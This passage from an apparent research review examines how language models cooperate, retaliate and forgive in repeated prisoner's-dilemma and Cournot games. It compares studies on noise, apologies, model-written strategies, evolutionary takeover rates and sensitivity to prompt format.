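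After two agents had settled on 3.75, the experimenters raised one firm's output to 5.625, the most profitable output for exploiting a cooperator. In the next round they cut it to 2.5 as an apology. The table shows how the other agent responded. The profits are calculated from the formula, using the same pairing of outputs as Yao and colleagues.

| Stage | Betrayer's output | Agent's output | Betrayer's profit | Agent's profit |
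|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| Betrayal and retaliation | 5.625 | 5 | 24.6 | 21.9 |
| Apology and return | 2.5 | 3.75 | 21.9 | 32.8 |

The agent retaliated once and then cooperated again, but the betrayer apologized by producing less than its cooperative share. This lowered the betrayer's own payoff and gave the agent an extra 4.7 points, three quarters of what the agent had lost. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents could also win back a partner by giving it extra reward. This test doesn't show whether the agent would forgive a partner that defects by accident and then resumes cooperation without compensating it.

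Yao and colleagues report one run of this test. The prompt they print for encouraging cooperation, which comes from a different game, tells agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits them. If the agents in the Cournot game had similar instructions, the experiment shows that Gemini Pro can follow a tit-for-tat rule, but it is weaker evidence of how the model behaves by default.

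### Forgiveness scores in a large tournament

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 established strategies. Games either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They define forgivingness as the share of a partner's defections after which the player cooperates in the next round. This is an estimate of q, the probability that a reactive player cooperates after a defection.

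They describe the models as nice, easily provoked and generous, like the best of the older strategies, but their main text gives no forgivingness scores to support this. Even q alone would not be enough, because a model with a high q could be either a generous reciprocator or an unconditional cooperator. Telling the two apart requires p − q, the degree of reciprocity.

Singh and colleagues also had partners change strategy partway through a game and compared the models with ten people. The study is weak evidence about forgiveness because its reported results are inconsistent. In one place they write that the models adapted more slowly than people, but in their table the models recovered in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. They also conclude that people cooperated more after the change, but the table shows cooperation rates of 62% for people and 67% for the models. With a partner that kept one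 strategy, they report that the models cooperated in 81% of moves and averaged 4.25 points. If both figures cover the same rounds, this is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points with these payoffs.

### Strategies that models write as programs

A model can also write a complete strategy in advance, which a program then follows. Its developer can read the strategy and test how it handles mistakes before using it. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies of three kinds: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. For each kind, each model wrote 25 strategies under each of three prompts:

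- Default described the game and asked for a strategy.
- Refine had the model criticise its first answer and rewrite it.
- Prose presented the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation, and only afterwards had the model turn its plan into a strategy for the game.

ChatGPT-4o converted all the strategies into code. The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds, with and without a 10% chance that each move would be reversed. The table shows the average payoff per round when two cooperative strategies met. The last three rows are for comparison and were calculated from the formulas for fixed strategies.

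| Pair | Without noise | With 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o, Prose | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Prose | 2.64 | 2.51 |
| Two unconditional cooperators | 3.00 | 2.89 |
| Two generous tit-for-tat players, forgiving 25% | 3.00 | 2.69 |
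| Two tit-for-tat players | 3.00 | 2.25 |

Without noise, the two models' Default strategies seem equally cooperative. With noise, ChatGPT-4o's strategies earn much more than tit-for-tat players and almost as much as generous players who forgive a quarter of defections, roughly the safe limit at this error rate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies earn less than tit-for-tat players, and so less than two players who choose their moves by coin toss. Unconditional cooperators lose 0.11 points to errors alone, so retaliation accounts for about 0.27 points of ChatGPT-4o's loss and 0.82 points of Claude's.

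Willis and colleagues noticed one difference that might explain this. Claude's strategies often compared their own total score with the partner's, while ChatGPT-4o's did not. A strategy that defects whenever its score falls behind will punish an accident, as an envious agent would. Willis and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they could do so by removing the comparison from the code and rerunning the matches.

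Claude's cooperative strategies lost only 0.13 points to noise when the game was described as a real situation (Prose), compared with 0.92 under Default. The Prose strategies also scored lower without noise, so part of the difference comes from their lower starting point. Willis and colleagues suggest that the realistic setting made it easier for the model to allow for accidents.

The extra leniency did not make aggression more profitable than cooperation. Under Prose with noise, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.53 against its cooperative strategies, while the cooperative strategies earned 2.74 against each other. The gap was larger under Default, where the corresponding payoffs were 2.17 and 2.62.

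### Newer models under noise

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. Both studies simulated populations of 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes. For each match, every player drew a random strategy matching its attitude. After each round of matches, a copy of one player replaced another, and high scorers were more likely to be copied. The simulation ended once all 12 players had the same attitude.

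The table shows how often aggressive and cooperative players took over under the Default prompt. Neutral players took over in the remaining runs. Each run started with four players of each kind, so if all three did equally well, each would take over a third of the time.

| Model | Aggressive, no noise | Aggressive, noise | Cooperative, no noise | Cooperative, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 49% | 40% |
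| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 49% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 53% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 49% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 53% | 42% |

Noise increased aggressive takeovers for all four newer models under all three prompts. Willis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in most of their populations and suggest that noise lets aggressive players pass off defections as accidents. In their noisy games, aggressive strategies still earned less than the others, but by a smaller margin. A simpler explanation is that chance decides more of the runs when payoffs are closer together, which moves every attitude's share of takeovers towards a third. Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive share is still below that, at 24%. In populations that began with eight aggressive players out of 12, where chance alone would give 67%, noise raised its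 aggressive takeovers from 12% to 60%.

Zúñiga Bolívar ran each simulation 500 times, so a rise from 2% to 24% is far too large to be chance variation between runs. But all the runs used the same 25 strategies per attitude, and another 25 from the same model might behave differently. The models also wrote separate strategies for the noisy games, so the comparison combines the effect of noise with the effect of changing the strategies.

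It is unclear whether newer models cope better with noise. Averaged over the three prompts, noise reduced cooperative takeovers by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar calls this difference only suggestive, since it is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.4) and the older model's figures come from only 100 runs each. Aggressive takeovers, however, rose more for the newer model, by an average of 17 points compared with 12 for the older one. The two measures disagree because the first counts takeovers by neutral strategies as a loss of cooperation, even though these strategies mostly reciprocate like the cooperative ones.

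Differences between companies' models are just as hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the largest number of aggressive takeovers in several settings, while GPT-5.4 Mini generally produced few. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found a similar contrast between Google's and OpenAI's models in tournaments with a different design. But in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, each company's own model turned its strategies into code, so a coding error could be mistaken for a difference in how aggressive the models are.

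Takeover rates are also weak evidence of how two cooperative strategies recover from a mistake. A more direct test would be to reverse one move in a match between them and count the rounds until both cooperate again. Since the strategies are programs, anyone with the code could run this test.

### How much the prompt's format matters

All these results could depend on details of the prompt that researchers consider unimportant. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this in ten-round games with 5/3/1/0 payoffs, running each version 30 times. They varied three things:

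- The persona told the model to be strategic and maximise its payoff, in plain prose, a descriptive bullet list or a table.
- The framing described the same game in neutral, moral or risk-related terms.
- The memory format presented past rounds as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics.

The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points, when two copies of a model played each other. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

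| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Memory format | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98% of moves when the persona was written in plain prose and in 23% when it was written as a bullet list. A researcher testing only one format could have concluded that the model almost always cooperated or that it mostly defected, depending on the format.

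The same change in the persona's format had less effect when GPT-5.2 played fixed programs, shifting cooperation by an average of 27 points. Reciprocity may explain this, because it can turn a small difference in willingness to cooperate into a large one. Two identical players with reactive strategies cooperate at a rate of q/(1 − r), so if r is 0.9, raising p and q by 0.01 each increases cooperation by 0.10. Against a partner that ignores the player's moves, the same increase in p and q raises the player's cooperation by only 0.01. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same amplification, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did not.

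Ye and colleagues measured cooperation in games without errors, so their results don't show whether format changes how a model responds to a single defection. Their largest effect came from personas, which Fontana and colleagues deliberately left out. Prompt effects are a bigger concern for the strategies in Willis and colleagues' study, because the prompts asked for aggressive or cooperative behaviour and the researchers did not vary the format of that request on its own.

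Memory format had the smallest effect for three of the four models, but the 13.8-point difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be real, even though 30 runs were too few to confirm it. The audit also kept the content of the history largely the same. Leaving out older rounds is a bigger change, as Llama 2 showed when it returned to cooperating with an opponent that always defected.

GPT-4 had good reason to become more forgiving when told that its partner could make mistakes, because a defection was then more likely to be accidental. Using a bullet list in the prompt gives a model no new information about its partner, so a large change in behavior is much harder to justify.

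*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper based on largely the same experiments, argues that stronger claims need wider checks. Even an exploratory result should not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. GPT-4's refusal to forgive held up across changes of format, but the finding covers only one model. The apology test doesn't yet meet the standard because it was run only once, on one model.

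### Prompted and trained forgiveness

A developer could make an agent more forgiving by adding a line about mistakes to its prompt. This needs no training, but the effect may disappear when someone rewrites the prompt. The line could also lead the agent to excuse deliberate defections as well as accidents. Training changes the agent's weights, so the behaviour doesn't depend on a particular instruction, although other wording in the prompt could still override it.

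The experiments with prompts can't show which part of a model's training made it forgiving or unforgiving. Willis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on human values makes models more cooperative, and Zúñiga Bolívar offers a similar explanation for the newer models, but neither study compared a model before and after fine-tuning. Models from different companies also differ in size, training data and other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

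Piche and colleagues compared training methods on the same model and showed that one of them teaches reciprocity, but their games contained no errors. A direct test would keep the prompt unchanged and compare how the agent responds to the same accidental defection before and after such training. It would also check whether the agent still retaliates against a partner that keeps defecting.
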